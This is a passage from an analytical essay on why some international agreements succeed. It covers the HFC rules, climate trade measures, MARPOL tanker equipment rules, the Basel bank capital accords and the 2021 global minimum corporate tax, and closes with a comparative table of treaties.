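Both ozone and climate treaties have covered hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which allows a closer comparison. Companies adopted HFCs to replace ozone-depleting chemicals, but HFCs are strong greenhouse gases. Kyoto included them in the same emissions targets as carbon dioxide and gave factories in developing countries tradable credits for destroying HFC-23. Barrett cites an estimate that destroying the gas could have cost less than €100 million, while the credits cost about €4.6 billion more. Some factories could earn almost twice as much from credits as from selling refrigerants, which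 gave them a reason to produce more HFC-23.

In 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to amend the treaty to phase down HFCs. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment, allAfrica reports. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year, and almost all parties have met their first targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The WMO expects the phase-down to prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by the end of the century.

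The Montreal Protocol's design also works for some climate gases, such as the HFCs covered by its 2016 Kigali Amendment. But by then manufacturers had substitutes for many uses of HFCs, and large chemical companies supported the amendment. Its ban on HFC trade with non-members does not start until 2033, so the threat of exclusion cannot be the only reason countries joined.

Carbon dioxide is much harder to replace than CFCs or HFCs. Fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, and the companies and countries that sell them are often badly placed to sell the alternatives. The evidence is consistent with low costs having made the leading countries willing to act on ozone, and good treaty design having then brought in the others and stopped production from moving elsewhere. The same design would help less with carbon dioxide until replacing fossil fuels becomes cheap for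 most of the countries that burn them.

### Are climate trade measures credible?

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would keep a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his simulations with 15 countries and regions, no useful coalition was stable without the tariff. A tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly all 15 at a carbon price of $25 a tonne, but at $100 a tonne even a 10 per cent tariff brought in far fewer.

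The club depends on members being willing to impose the tariff and outsiders not retaliating. The earlier example with 100 states ignored the harm that the tariff does to members. If each restriction hurts the member as much as the outsider, joining becomes worthwhile only once there are 75 members instead of 50, because new members must give up trade with everyone still outside. Barrett adds that severe penalties are less believable than mild ones, and that using a tariff to enforce a treaty others think is unfair could start a trade war.

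Trade penalties work in some disputes. In 2003 President Bush dropped illegal tariffs on steel after the European Union prepared to retaliate against American products, including citrus fruit from Florida, an important state in the coming election. But the European Union was defending its own exporters and could target a single country. A climate club would have to penalise several large economies at once, for a benefit it shares with the whole world.

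A border charge is more credible because it protects the members' own industries. Since January 2026 the European Union has applied one to imports of steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Importers owe roughly what a European producer would have paid for the same emissions, minus any carbon price paid abroad. Foreign governments can therefore collect that money themselves by pricing carbon. China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, though it had long planned to do so.

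The charge is hard to calculate because two identical steel beams can have very different emissions, depending on the furnace and the electricity supply. With CFCs, customs officers only needed to know what was in the product. Exporters can also send their cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. If they do, European industry is safer but total emissions hardly change.

Large countries outside an agreement can also make threats. In October 2025, governments were about to adopt a charge on emissions from international shipping. The United States threatened the charge's supporters with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions, and governments voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision.

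## Oil tankers: why equipment rules worked where discharge limits failed

Governments had more success with another kind of pollution from ships, the oil that tankers deliberately dumped at sea. They first limited how much oil a tanker could discharge, but captains widely ignored the limits. Later, governments required tankers to have certain equipment, and nearly all owners complied, although the equipment cost far more than obeying the limits. Both kinds of rule applied to the same industry and countries, so this comparison is cleaner than the one between ozone and climate.

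### Why tankers dumped oil

An empty tanker floats too high to sail safely, so after unloading it takes on seawater as ballast. *An Economic Analysis of Controls on the Discharge of Oil at Sea* (Heaver and Waters, 1974) puts this at 20 per cent of the ship's carrying capacity in good weather and about 50 per cent in rough seas. Crews pumped most of this water into the empty cargo tanks and washed out other tanks with jets of seawater. The water mixed with oil stuck to the tank walls, and crews pumped the mixture overboard before reaching the next loading port.

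About 0.4 per cent of an oil cargo stays in the tanks after unloading, according to *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, by the political scientist Mitchell (1995). For an average tanker, that came to 400 tons a voyage. Tankers together discharged at least a million tons a year, about twice as much as accidents spilled. The oil killed seabirds and could drift onto beaches many miles away.

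On the high seas, a ship is mainly under the jurisdiction of its flag state, the country where it is registered. A flag state that policed its tankers would have raised their costs, while most of the benefit would have gone to other countries in the form of cleaner beaches. Owners could move their ships to a more lenient register, such as Liberia's or Panama's, so strict flag states risked losing business in a race to the bottom. Mitchell observes that countries with large shipping interests had little wish to regulate tankers, and that those wanting cleaner seas could do little to regulate them.

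### Limits that nobody could enforce

Britain called the first conference on oil pollution at sea in 1954. The resulting *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution of the Sea by Oil* (1954) barred tankers from discharging mixtures with 100 or more parts of oil per million in certain zones, mostly within 50 miles of land. The convention made a breach an offence under the law of the tanker's flag state (United Nations Treaty Series, 1959).

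In 1962 governments amended the rules to extend the prohibited zones and ban large new ships from discharging oil anywhere. But a captain who thought it unreasonable or impracticable to keep the oil on board could still dump it outside the zones and report the reasons to the flag state (Admiralty & Maritime Law Guide).

During the 1960s more tankers adopted a cheaper way to keep oil out of the sea, called "load on top". The crew pumps the oily water into one tank, waits for the oil to rise, drains the water from the bottom, and loads the next cargo on top of the remaining oil. In 1969 governments rewrote the limits around this method, with strong support from the oil companies. Tankers could discharge oil only while under way and more than 50 miles from land, at no more than 60 litres per mile. They could discharge no more than 1/15,000 of their cargo capacity per voyage. A tanker with a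 capacity of 100,000 tons could therefore discharge less than 7 tons instead of 400.

Many tankers belonged to independent firms that carried oil for a fee, and these firms had little financial reason to meet the limits. Mitchell estimates that careful procedures could save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage, but the saved oil belonged to the owner of the cargo, often an oil company. Heaver and Waters point out that the leftover oil took up between 0.4 and just over 1 per cent of a ship's capacity, which the shipowner could otherwise have filled with paying cargo.

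Catching violators was difficult, even after later changes let coastal countries prosecute some of them:

| Limit | How a breach could come to light | Who could prosecute |
|---|---|---|
| No visible oil near coasts | Aircraft or patrol ships see a slick | The country that detected it |
| 60 litres per mile elsewhere | Aircraft or patrol ships see a slick | The flag state |
| 1/15,000 of capacity per voyage | Inspectors at the loading port find clean tanks | The country that detected it or the flag state |

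A pilot who spotted a slick still had to show which ship had made it, and crews could discharge at night. Nobody could measure 60 litres per mile from the air. The voyage limit was easier to check, because a tanker that had kept its leftover oil would arrive with some on board. But only officials in oil-exporting countries could check, and they had little reason to delay their customers' ships. According to Heaver and Waters, those countries had also done the least to build facilities where tankers could leave oily water.

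Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) report in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that tankers discharged three to thirty times the legal limit from 1954 to 1978, a figure they take from Mitchell's work. Measured against the voyage limit, that would be roughly 20 to 200 tons for a tanker with a capacity of 100,000 tons. The comparison is a little unfair because the 1969 limits took effect only in January 1978, so some captains who exceeded them earlier were breaking no law.

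### Equipment that ports could inspect

Governments adopted the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL) in 1973 and revised it in 1978, before it had taken effect. The revised version kept the discharge limits and added requirements for two kinds of equipment. Segregated ballast tanks carry only seawater and have their own pumps and pipes, so the ballast never touches oil. With crude oil washing, the crew sprays the cargo tanks with some of the crude cargo during unloading. The crude dissolves the residue better than water does, and the crew pumps both ashore.

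Large tankers built before 1980 needed either segregated ballast tanks or crude oil washing systems. Those built from 1980 to 1982 needed the tanks, and later ones needed both. The oil rules took effect on 2 October 1983, according to Slov-Lex (2025), Slovakia's official database of laws.

Most shipping countries opposed the equipment rules. According to Mitchell, segregated ballast cost about $5 million per tanker and added $1,500 to each voyage, and the owner got nothing in return. Heaver and Waters cite a study that estimated better use of load on top would cost about $390 million for the entire 1971 world fleet. At $5 million each, that would have paid for segregated ballast on only 78 ships. The shipping countries agreed largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have been even more expensive.

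An owner who wanted to leave out the ballast tanks needed other people's help. A shipyard had to build the vessel without them. A classification society, a private body that checks ships' design and construction, had to approve it, and insurers rely on that approval. The flag state, or a society acting for it, had to issue a false pollution prevention certificate.

Any port the tanker visited could then check the certificate and inspect the ship. MARPOL let port authorities detain a tanker without waiting for the flag state, and hold it until it no longer threatened the marine environment. Singapore's *Prevention of Pollution of the Sea (Oil) Regulations 2006*, for example, require officials to stop such a ship from sailing, though they may let it go to the nearest suitable repair yard.

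Detention cost a tanker's owner about $20,000 a day in lost business, far more than a typical fine for dumping. Segregated ballast tanks cost about the same as 250 days of detention, but a port could hold a ship that lacked them until the owner installed them, so the owner would end up paying for both the delay and the tanks.

A tanker that lacks required equipment also lacks it at every port call, so even occasional inspections are likely to find the violation. If a tanker makes 12 port calls a year and each call has a one in ten chance of inspection, inspectors have a 72 per cent chance of finding the missing equipment within a year and a 92 per cent chance within two. The evidence of an illegal discharge, by contrast, may disperse within days.

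### Mitchell's comparison

In *Regime design matters*, Mitchell (1994) compared compliance with the discharge limits and the equipment rules. Discharges had been many times the limit, while compliance with the equipment rules was "almost perfect", a phrase Downs and colleagues quote from his book. Differences between countries or periods could not explain this gap, because both kinds of rule applied to the same countries over the same years. Owners and captains also had strong financial reasons to break both.

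Mitchell attributes the difference to how the rules worked. Equipment rules made violations easier to detect and exposed violators to severe, credible penalties. Enforcing them cost governments little because surveyors and port inspectors were already at work. The rules also prevented most violations, since an owner could hardly get an illegal tanker built and certified.

This is stronger evidence than most treaty studies offer. States often comply with a treaty because it requires little more than they would have done anyway. But tanker owners obeyed the equipment rules even though the industry had opposed them and had supported the discharge limits that tankers broke.

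Scholars disagree about which feature of the equipment rules mattered most. Some argue that governments usually comply with treaties if they have enough information and help, and that punishment contributes little. Downs and colleagues cite the tankers as evidence against this view, arguing that inspections would have achieved much less if ports could not have detained the ships that failed. Mitchell's comparison cannot separate the effects of detection and punishment, because the equipment rules improved both.

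### Other explanations

American pressure is the most serious rival explanation. Mitchell (1993), in *Intentional Oil Pollution*, describes how leadership passed from Britain, which was moderately committed and powerful, to the United States, which cared much more and had far more influence. In 1977, after a series of tanker accidents in its waters, the US government threatened to impose its own equipment rules on ships visiting its ports. Owners who wanted to ship oil to the United States might therefore have fitted the tanks without any treaty.

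The threat explains why other governments accepted the equipment rules, and probably some of the compliance. It does not explain why the discharge limits did so badly, since the United States also wanted less dumping. American power could achieve more with equipment rules because inspectors could look inside a tanker in Houston but could not see what its crew did in the Indian Ocean.

Heaver and Waters predicted in 1974 that higher oil prices would discourage dumping, and crude oil washing fits that prediction fairly well. Barker and Allsop of BP's shipping company say in *Crude Oil Washing* that large tankers adopted the method to spend less time washing with water, and that it also left much less oil on board. The 1978 conference then accepted it as an alternative to segregated ballast for existing ships. Older tankers that chose crude oil washing are therefore weak evidence for the treaty's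 influence. Segregated ballast is better evidence because it saved owners no money, and they kept fitting it after oil prices collapsed in 1986.

Replacing old ships would not necessarily have made the fleet cleaner, because owners had a reason to order new tankers without segregated ballast, which would have been cheaper to build and could have carried more oil for their size. Because there were too many tankers for the available cargoes in the early 1980s, a rule that reduced every ship's capacity may have helped owners as a group by supporting freight rates, but each owner would still have gained by evading it. Many old ships also remained in the fleet. In 1991, 29 per cent of the world's tankers were more than 20 years old, according to a European Commission report cited in Oil & Gas Journal's *Tanker Industry Progressing in Clearing Up Operations*.

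The rules' effect on oil pollution is harder to measure. Tankers with segregated ballast still have to wash their cargo tanks, which leaves oily water to dispose of. The US National Academies' 2022 assessment, *Oil in the Sea IV*, reports that ships' routine discharges have fallen, but its figures assume that every ship fully complies with MARPOL, so they are not evidence that ships do.

### Choosing where to apply a rule

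The tanker rules succeeded once governments regulated how shipyards built tankers instead of what crews did at sea. Few yards could build a large tanker, and the finished ship had to visit ports in oil-importing countries that cared about their beaches. Mitchell (1994) argues in *Heterogeneities at Two Levels* that success depended on rules that took advantage of existing differences in preferences and power. A few committed importers could enforce the equipment rules without waiting for Liberia or Panama. As with the trade restrictions in the ozone treaty, access to the importers' markets was worth more to an owner than the cost of complying.

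A uniform equipment rule can be wasteful. Heaver and Waters argued that requirements should vary by route and type of ship, because oil does more harm in some places than in others and some ships cost more to equip. Governments instead adopted an expensive standard for nearly all large new tankers, partly because inspectors could check it. Proposals to regulate AI through its chips and data centres involve a similar choice between efficiency and ease of inspection.

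Equipment also works less well if a crew has to keep using it properly. Every large ship collects oily water in its engine room, and MARPOL requires a separator to clean it before discharge. Some crews have bypassed the separator with a removable hose, known as a "magic pipe", and hidden the hose before inspectors arrived. Once a ship has segregated ballast tanks, however, the crew saves nothing by putting seawater in the cargo tanks instead.

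Seas At Risk's *The State of Shipping and Oceans* (2023) attributes 90 per cent of the oil discharged by ships to deliberate illegal dumping. The exact share is doubtful, because Seas At Risk is a campaign group and illegal dumping is hard to measure. But the report also describes prosecutions as rare and penalties as negligible, which suggests that discharge limits are still enforced almost as weakly as they were in the 1960s.

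### Tankers outside the system

Private checks can also fail. Classification societies compete for customers, so the owner of a poor ship can look for a more lenient society. BP said in March 1992 that it considered 40 per cent of the largest tankers unfit to hire, according to Maritime Reporter (1992).

A larger gap has opened since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Western governments barred their insurers and shipping firms from handling Russian oil sold above a price cap. Hundreds of ageing tankers, often called the "shadow fleet", now carry oil from Russia, Iran and Venezuela with obscure owners and sometimes under false flags. Many have doubtful insurance and avoid ports with strict inspectors. Governments had relied on the same insurers and ports to prevent pollution, so sanctions gave some owners a reason to avoid the pollution controls too.

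In December 2024 Finnish authorities boarded the *Eagle S*, a tanker registered in the Cook Islands, because they suspected its anchor had damaged an undersea power cable. Inspectors found 32 faults and stopped the ship from sailing until the owner had repaired the most serious ones. But in October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed the criminal case against three of its officers. The damage had occurred outside Finland's territorial waters, and the court held that only the flag state or the officers' home countries could prosecute.

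Most shadow tankers still have segregated ballast, because they were built after 1982 and removing the tanks would make no sense. Owners can more easily neglect maintenance and insurance, so the main danger now is a major spill that nobody can be made to pay for.

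## Bank capital and corporate tax: stopping states from undercutting each other

Banks and multinational companies can choose countries with lenient rules, as many tanker owners did when they chose which flag their ships flew. A bank can book a loan in another financial centre, and a drug company can transfer a patent, along with the profits it earns, to a subsidiary on a low-tax island. Governments have tried to stop each other from competing for this business. The Basel Accord of 1988 set a minimum for how much of their owners' money banks must put at risk, and in 2021 most countries agreed on a minimum tax for large companies.

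### When undercutting pays

A small country has more to gain from undercutting other countries' tax rates than a large one does. The simplest theory of regulatory competition leaves out this difference and predicts a race to the bottom among all governments. Suppose companies earn 1,000 in a large country and 50 in a small one. Both countries tax profits at 30 per cent, so they collect 300 and 15. The small country then cuts its rate to 15 per cent, and companies shift 100 of their profits there. It now collects 22.5. The large country's revenue falls to 270, but it does better to accept that loss than to match the cut, which would win the profits back but leave it collecting only 150.

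Actual tax rates fit this pattern fairly well. The average corporate rate across countries fell from about 40 per cent in 1980 to about 24 per cent in 2020. Large countries cut their rates too, but none came close to the zero rate in Bermuda and the Cayman Islands.

Strict rules sometimes spread instead. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect" in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. California had stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and it was too big a market for car makers to give up. Once they built cleaner cars for California, they had less reason to oppose the same limits elsewhere, and in 1990 Congress raised the national standard to roughly California's level. A manufacturer cannot escape a rule on what it sells by moving its factory, and the same would hold for a rule on AI systems sold in a large market. Companies can escape taxes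 and bank rules more easily, because these mostly depend on where a company is based or books its business.

Reputation can also give states a reason to set strict rules. Other banks and depositors may charge a bank more for funds, or refuse to lend to it, if its home country supervises it badly.

### Who sets the rules for everyone else

*The International Politics of Harmonization* (Simmons 2001) explains why some financial rules spread without much help from an institution. At the time, the United States and Britain dominated world finance, and American markets were so large that US regulators could adopt a rule whether or not others followed. The outcome then depended on whether other countries gained by copying the rule, and on how much the dominant centre was harmed if they didn't.

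| | Others gain by copying | Others gain by staying different |
|---|---|---|
| **Serious harm to the dominant centre if they differ** | Bank capital: markets spread the rule, and an institution supplies information and training | Money laundering: the dominant centre applies political pressure, and an institution monitors and penalises |
| **Little harm** | Accounting standards: companies adopt them to sell shares in New York, and the institution is weak | Sharing information about securities fraud: regulators make deals in pairs |

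Money laundering shows why an institution is sometimes necessary. The fewer countries offer secret bank accounts, the more the remaining ones can charge for them, so each country that stops gives the rest more reason to continue. In 1988 the US Congress gave the president power to cut foreign banks off from American payment systems if they refused to record large cash deposits. This achieved little, partly because officials feared retaliation. The next year the rich countries created the Financial Action Task Force, which reviews each member's laws and warns banks against dealing with the worst offenders. Turkey changed its laws under this pressure, but Simmons describes overall progress as slow and incomplete.

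Corporate tax belongs in the same cell as money laundering. A haven gains by keeping its rate low, and other countries lose revenue.

Daniel Drezner goes further in *All Politics Is Global* (2007). He argues that global rules work when the governments with the largest markets, chiefly the United States and the European Union, agree on them, and fail when they don't. Smaller countries follow because they need access to those markets. International organisations still help with monitoring and make the rules look more legitimate, but they don't decide the outcome. Bach and Newman compare rules on securities and on personal data in *Even Giants*, and argue that regulatory capacity matters alongside market size. A government can make little use of a huge market if no agency has the expertise and legal power to keep companies out of it.

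Drezner's claim is hard to test if the only evidence of what the great powers wanted is what they signed. Bank capital and the minimum tax are useful cases because the American position on each changed after the agreement.

### The 8 per cent rule

A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if it sold everything it owned and repaid its debts. Losses come out of capital first, so a bank with more of it is safer for depositors and for the banks that lend to it. But capital costs a bank more than borrowing does. If shareholders expect 15 per cent a year and lenders 5 per cent, a bank funded with 8 per cent capital must earn 5.8 per cent on its assets to satisfy both. A rival with 3 per cent capital needs only 5.3 per cent, so it can offer cheaper loans.

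The Basel Accord, named after the Swiss city where the central bankers met, required capital of at least 8 per cent of a bank's assets after weighting them for risk. Suppose a bank holds $50 million in American government bonds, $100 million in home loans and $100 million in loans to companies:

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | $50m | 0% | $0 |
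| Home loans | $100m | 50% | $50m |
| Company loans | $100m | 100% | $100m |
| Total | $250m | | $150m |

The bank needs capital equal to 8 per cent of $150 million, or $12 million. It could buy another $100 million of government bonds without needing more capital.

American regulators wanted tougher capital rules after the bank troubles of the 1980s, but American banks objected that foreign rivals would undercut them. They worried most about Japanese banks, which had captured over a third of international lending. In January 1987 the United States and Britain announced a joint standard. Foreign banks would probably have to meet it in New York and London, where most large ones did business. By some accounts, Simmons reports, Japan, Germany and France accepted the standard with minor changes because they feared their banks might otherwise fail to meet it in those two cities. The central bankers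 of the Group of Ten rich countries adopted it that December and gave their banks until 1992 to comply.

### Safer banks or costlier rivals?

One explanation of the Basel Accord is that it was a public good. Between 1983 and 1997, banks' claims on other banks averaged about 58 per cent of their assets, so one failure could bring down banks in several countries. Every country therefore gained from stronger banks everywhere, but each hesitated to raise its own banks' costs unless others did the same.

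Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, reject this account. They argue that American politicians were trying to satisfy two groups at home: voters, who resented paying for the banks' bad loans to developing countries and wanted stricter rules, and the banks, which wanted to stay competitive. An international rule satisfied both by raising costs for foreign banks as well. In their account, other governments agreed only after the United States had used its market power to rule out keeping the status quo.

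The pressure on Japan supports their view of how the agreement came about, and Simmons also doubts that every country gained. It is less clear that the Accord shifted costs to foreign banks. In a 1996 study of share prices, the finance scholar John Wagster found that shareholders of Japan's international banks gained about 32 per cent over the events leading up to the Accord. Japan had won a concession that let banks count 45 per cent of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital. This helped Japanese banks until the Tokyo stock market collapsed in 1990, when falling share prices reduced the capital they could count under the rule.

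The public-good account better explains what happened later. In a 1994 survey, all 129 responding countries had some capital requirement, and 92 per cent used a risk-weighted method like Basel's, though most had no obligation to. The head of Australia's central bank said countries that did not follow risked having their banks "perceived as somewhat inferior institutions". But it was easier to copy the 8 per cent figure than to make banks sound. Indonesia adopted it after the Asian financial crisis, when bringing its banks up to the standard would cost an estimated 15 per cent of national income.

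### Working around the ratio

The Accord stopped countries from competing openly on the capital ratio, so banks competed by taking risks it measured badly, much as navies had turned to cruisers in the 1920s. Loans to secure and struggling companies both had a risk weight of 100 per cent, so they required the same capital. The riskier loans paid more interest, which gave banks a reason to keep them and sell the safer ones. Promises to lend for less than a year required no capital. Before 2008, many banks moved mortgage investments into separate companies and backed them with such promises. When the investments lost value, the banks took the losses.

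A second version, Basel II, appeared in 2004 and was meant to measure risk better by letting large banks use their own models. *Distributional Consequences* (Lall, 2014) describes intense battles over these rules between large international banks, smaller regional lenders and banks in emerging markets. Large banks could use the models to reduce their own capital requirements. The British lender Northern Rock won permission to use its model in mid-2007 and, because it needed less capital, announced a higher dividend. Depositors queued to withdraw their money that September, and the government later took the bank over.

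After the financial crisis, the Basel Committee agreed on Basel III. It requires banks to hold common equity, the capital that absorbs losses most reliably, equal to at least 7 per cent of their risk-weighted assets, and more for the largest banks. Under the final rules of 2017, a bank that uses its own model must count at least 72.5 per cent of the risk-weighted assets the standard method gives. If the model in the example above reduced the bank's weighted assets from $150 million to $90 million, the bank would still have to use about $109 million.

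### The United States loosens its version

Basel III is not legally binding, and countries write it into their own laws. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), American regulators proposed a version in 2023 that would have raised capital requirements by 16 per cent for the bank groups it covered, and a revised version in 2024 that would have raised them by 9 per cent for the biggest. They never finalised the earlier proposal. Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules* reports that critics said that proposal could weaken American banks against foreign rivals.

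In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed cutting capital requirements instead. Banking Dive reports that Michael Barr, who had led the earlier attempts, was the only one of its seven governors to vote against the proposal. In his *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2026), he calculated that the package and planned changes to stress tests would reduce the largest banks' common equity requirements by 4.8 per cent. He counted more than 20 important ways the package was weaker than Basel III. For trading risks, Basel III uses the standard calculation as a minimum for banks with their own models, while the American proposal makes it a maximum. Barr feared that this could start a "race to the bottom".

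The Basel III part of the package would raise requirements by an average of 1.4 per cent for some banks, according to Mondaq's *Loosening the Reins*. The overall reduction comes from the other parts, including a lower surcharge for the biggest banks. In the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026), regulators say the new rules would match risks more closely and leave capital well above its level before the 2008 crisis. On 1 December 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Fed's head of supervision, told Congress that she expected to finalise the rules soon.

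Other governments had begun delaying their own rules before the Americans proposed the cut. In January 2025 Britain postponed its version of Basel III until 2027, saying it wanted to see what the United States would do. The European Union applied most of the rules in 2025 but has twice delayed the rules on trading, most recently until January 2027, for similar reasons.

Simmons assumed that the United States would not relax its rules because of foreign competition. The Fed's stated reasons for its 2026 cut are mainly domestic, so the cut is not a clear counterexample. But the British and European delays suggest that the mechanism she described also works in reverse. If banks adopt high standards because US regulators require them, they have less reason to keep those standards once US regulators require less. The Basel Committee can report that a country has departed from the agreement, but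 it cannot penalise the country.

### A tax that another country can collect

The minimum tax relies less on reputation. In October 2021, 136 countries and territories agreed that corporate groups with yearly revenue above €750 million should pay at least 15 per cent tax in every country where they operate. They negotiated through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. A government can still set any rate, but if a company pays less than 15 per cent there, another country may collect the difference.

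Suppose a German group earns €100 million in an imaginary country, Lowland, which taxes profits at 5 per cent, 10 percentage points below the 15 per cent minimum. The rules exempt an amount of profit equal to a small share of the group's payroll and equipment there. If payroll and equipment total €100 million and the share is 5 per cent, €5 million is exempt. The top-up tax is 10 per cent of the remaining €95 million, or €9.5 million.

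| Lowland's policy | Lowland collects | Germany collects | The group pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% tax, no top-up | €5m | €9.5m | €14.5m |
| No tax, no top-up | €0 | €14.25m | €14.25m |
| 5% tax and its own top-up | €14.5m | €0 | €14.5m |

If Lowland abolishes its tax, it loses €5 million in revenue and the group saves only €0.25 million. If it instead introduces its own top-up tax, it collects another €9.5 million and the group pays no more than before. Lowland therefore gains by charging the minimum even if it never signed the agreement.

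Three rules decide who collects the top-up. The low-tax country has first claim. If it doesn't collect, the parent company's country can do so under the "income inclusion rule". If that country doesn't either, other countries where the group has staff and equipment can divide the top-up among themselves under the "undertaxed profits rule". Without this last rule, a group could escape the top-up by moving its headquarters to a country outside the agreement.

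The ozone treaty's trade measures also penalized countries that stayed out, but members had to give up some trade to apply them. A country that applies the top-up tax earns money from it, which makes the threat to apply it easier to believe. The tax agreement also doesn't need every country to join, because tax havens have a reason to follow if enough large economies apply the rules.

Some havens have followed, including Bermuda, which introduced a 15 per cent tax on large groups in 2025. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Bermuda, Guernsey and Jersey all expect large windfalls, although some there had feared that companies would leave. Ireland's government, which had long charged 12.5 per cent, expects the top-up to raise €5 billion next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate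 tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026).

### The American exemption

President Biden's government had pushed for the 2021 agreement, but Congress never passed the laws to apply it. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States. American companies still faced the backstop, which let European countries tax them on profits earned in a third country. That May the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised taxes on investors from countries that applied the backstop to American companies.

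In June 2025 the other G7 countries agreed to exempt groups with an American parent, and Congress dropped the retaliatory tax. According to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026), the official reason for the exemption was that US law already taxed domestic and foreign profits robustly enough. The wider group of countries, by then 147, approved the arrangement on 5 January 2026, and the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2026) calls it "side by side". From 2026, American groups are exempt from the income inclusion rule and the backstop but still pay any top-up tax that a low-tax country itself charges, according to EY (2026).

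Other countries can apply for the same treatment if their tax systems are strict enough. So far only the United States has it, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax*.

The American system, by contrast, is based on a company's average tax rate across all foreign countries, not its rate in each one. Suppose an American group earns €100 million in Lowland, taxed at 5 per cent, and €100 million in another country, taxed at 25 per cent. Its average rate is 15 per cent, and the United States generally charges no more tax once the average reaches about 14 per cent. If Lowland has no top-up tax of its own, the American group pays €9.5 million less than a German group with the same profits.

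Lowland may then want to undercut again. Suppose it hosts one German group and two American ones, each earning €100 million there. If it charges a top-up and the American groups leave, it collects €14.5 million from the German group. If it drops the top-up and all three stay, it collects €5 million from each, or €15 million in total. With only one American group, or if the American groups would stay anyway, Lowland collects more by keeping the top-up. The exemption therefore weakens the agreement most in havens that depend on American companies with little reason to stay. Ireland also depends heavily on American companies, but they have factories and thousands of employees there. Its forecast suggests it expects them to stay and pay.

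The same package allows more competition through subsidies. Some tax breaks for research, wages or production now count as tax paid, up to about 5.5 per cent of the company's payroll or of the yearly depreciation of its equipment, whichever is larger. In the earlier example, if payroll was €40 million and depreciation was lower, Lowland could return up to €2.2 million to the group without triggering a top-up elsewhere. Speck asks whether countries will now compete through these incentives instead of tax rates. They may, but the limit depends on real employees and equipment, so a haven with a few offices cannot offer much.

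RegFollower reports that critics call the package a carve-out for powerful multinationals, expect it to cost governments billions, and see the momentum on global tax reform moving to the United Nations. Drezner's argument fits this episode well, since the rules changed when the largest economy opposed them. It fits the years before 2025 less well, because European countries began collecting the tax in 2024 although the United States had not adopted it, and low-tax countries followed. The top-up tax could make staying out unprofitable for Bermuda, but not for a country able to retaliate against every country that applied it.

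The members have promised to examine by 2029 whether the exemption distorts competition, and to correct any substantial problem. They decide by consensus, so the United States could block a correction.

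## What separates the successes from the failures

The minimum tax reached Bermuda but not the United States, which could retaliate. Agreements on weapons and pollution also depend on who would punish a violator and what they would gain by doing so. The table lists this with the other conditions that theory suggests are important. "Essential states" are those whose refusal would have made the agreement pointless, and "game" means the strategic situation states faced before they agreed.

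| Agreement | Essential states | Game | Value of a secret lead | Detection | Who punishes, and why | Side payments | Capacity to adapt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1922 | 3 | Assurance | Low | Easy | Rival navies, for their own safety | Limits on Pacific bases | Low | Mostly kept until 1936 |
| Long-range missiles, 1972–2026 | 2 | Assurance | Low | Easy for silos, harder for warheads | The rival, for its own safety | None | Moderate: a new treaty each time | Mostly kept, then lapsed |
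| Baruch Plan, 1946 | 2 | Assurance, with little confidence | Very high | Hard without inspectors | A UN majority, against a great power | Civilian nuclear energy | High on paper | Rejected |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 2 superpowers and each state able to build a bomb | Mostly assurance | High | Easy at declared plants, hard elsewhere | Great powers, when it suits them | Civilian nuclear technology | Moderate: a voluntary protocol | Nine nuclear states, a few cheats |
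| Biological weapons, 1972 | Each state with the industry | Prisoner's dilemma for states that want the weapons | Uncertain | Very hard | Nobody | Access to biotechnology | Low: consensus | Huge Soviet programme |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | 2 with most of the stocks | Assurance | Low | Easy for stockpiles, hard for small amounts | Members, mildly | Help for Russia | Moderate | Declared stocks destroyed, Syria cheated |
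| Ozone, 1987 | Main producers, later China and India | Prisoner's dilemma for poorer states | None | Moderate | Members, to protect their own producers | A fund for switching | High: two-thirds vote | Nearly complete phase-out |
| Climate, 1997 and 2015 | About a dozen large emitters | Prisoner's dilemma | None | Easy | Nobody | Credits, loans, grants | Low, then high | Emissions rose |
| Tanker discharge limits, 1954 | Main shipping states | Prisoner's dilemma | None | Hard | Flag states, with no reason to | None | Moderate | Widely broken |
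| Tanker equipment, 1978 | A few oil importers | Prisoner's dilemma | None | Easy | Ports, to protect their coasts | None | Moderate | Almost full compliance |
| Bank capital, 1988 | United States, Britain | Assurance | Low | Easy for the ratio, hard for risk | Regulators and other banks, for their own safety | A concession to Japan | High | Widely copied, then evaded and loosened |
| Minimum tax, 2021 | United States, European Union | Prisoner's dilemma | None | Easy | Other tax authorities, for revenue | None | Low: consensus | Havens followed, United States exempt |

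Anyone who fills in such a table already knows how the cases ended, which can bias the entries. Even with only two values each, seven conditions can combine in 128 ways, so twelve cases can suggest patterns but cannot separate one cause from another.

### What goes with success, and what does not

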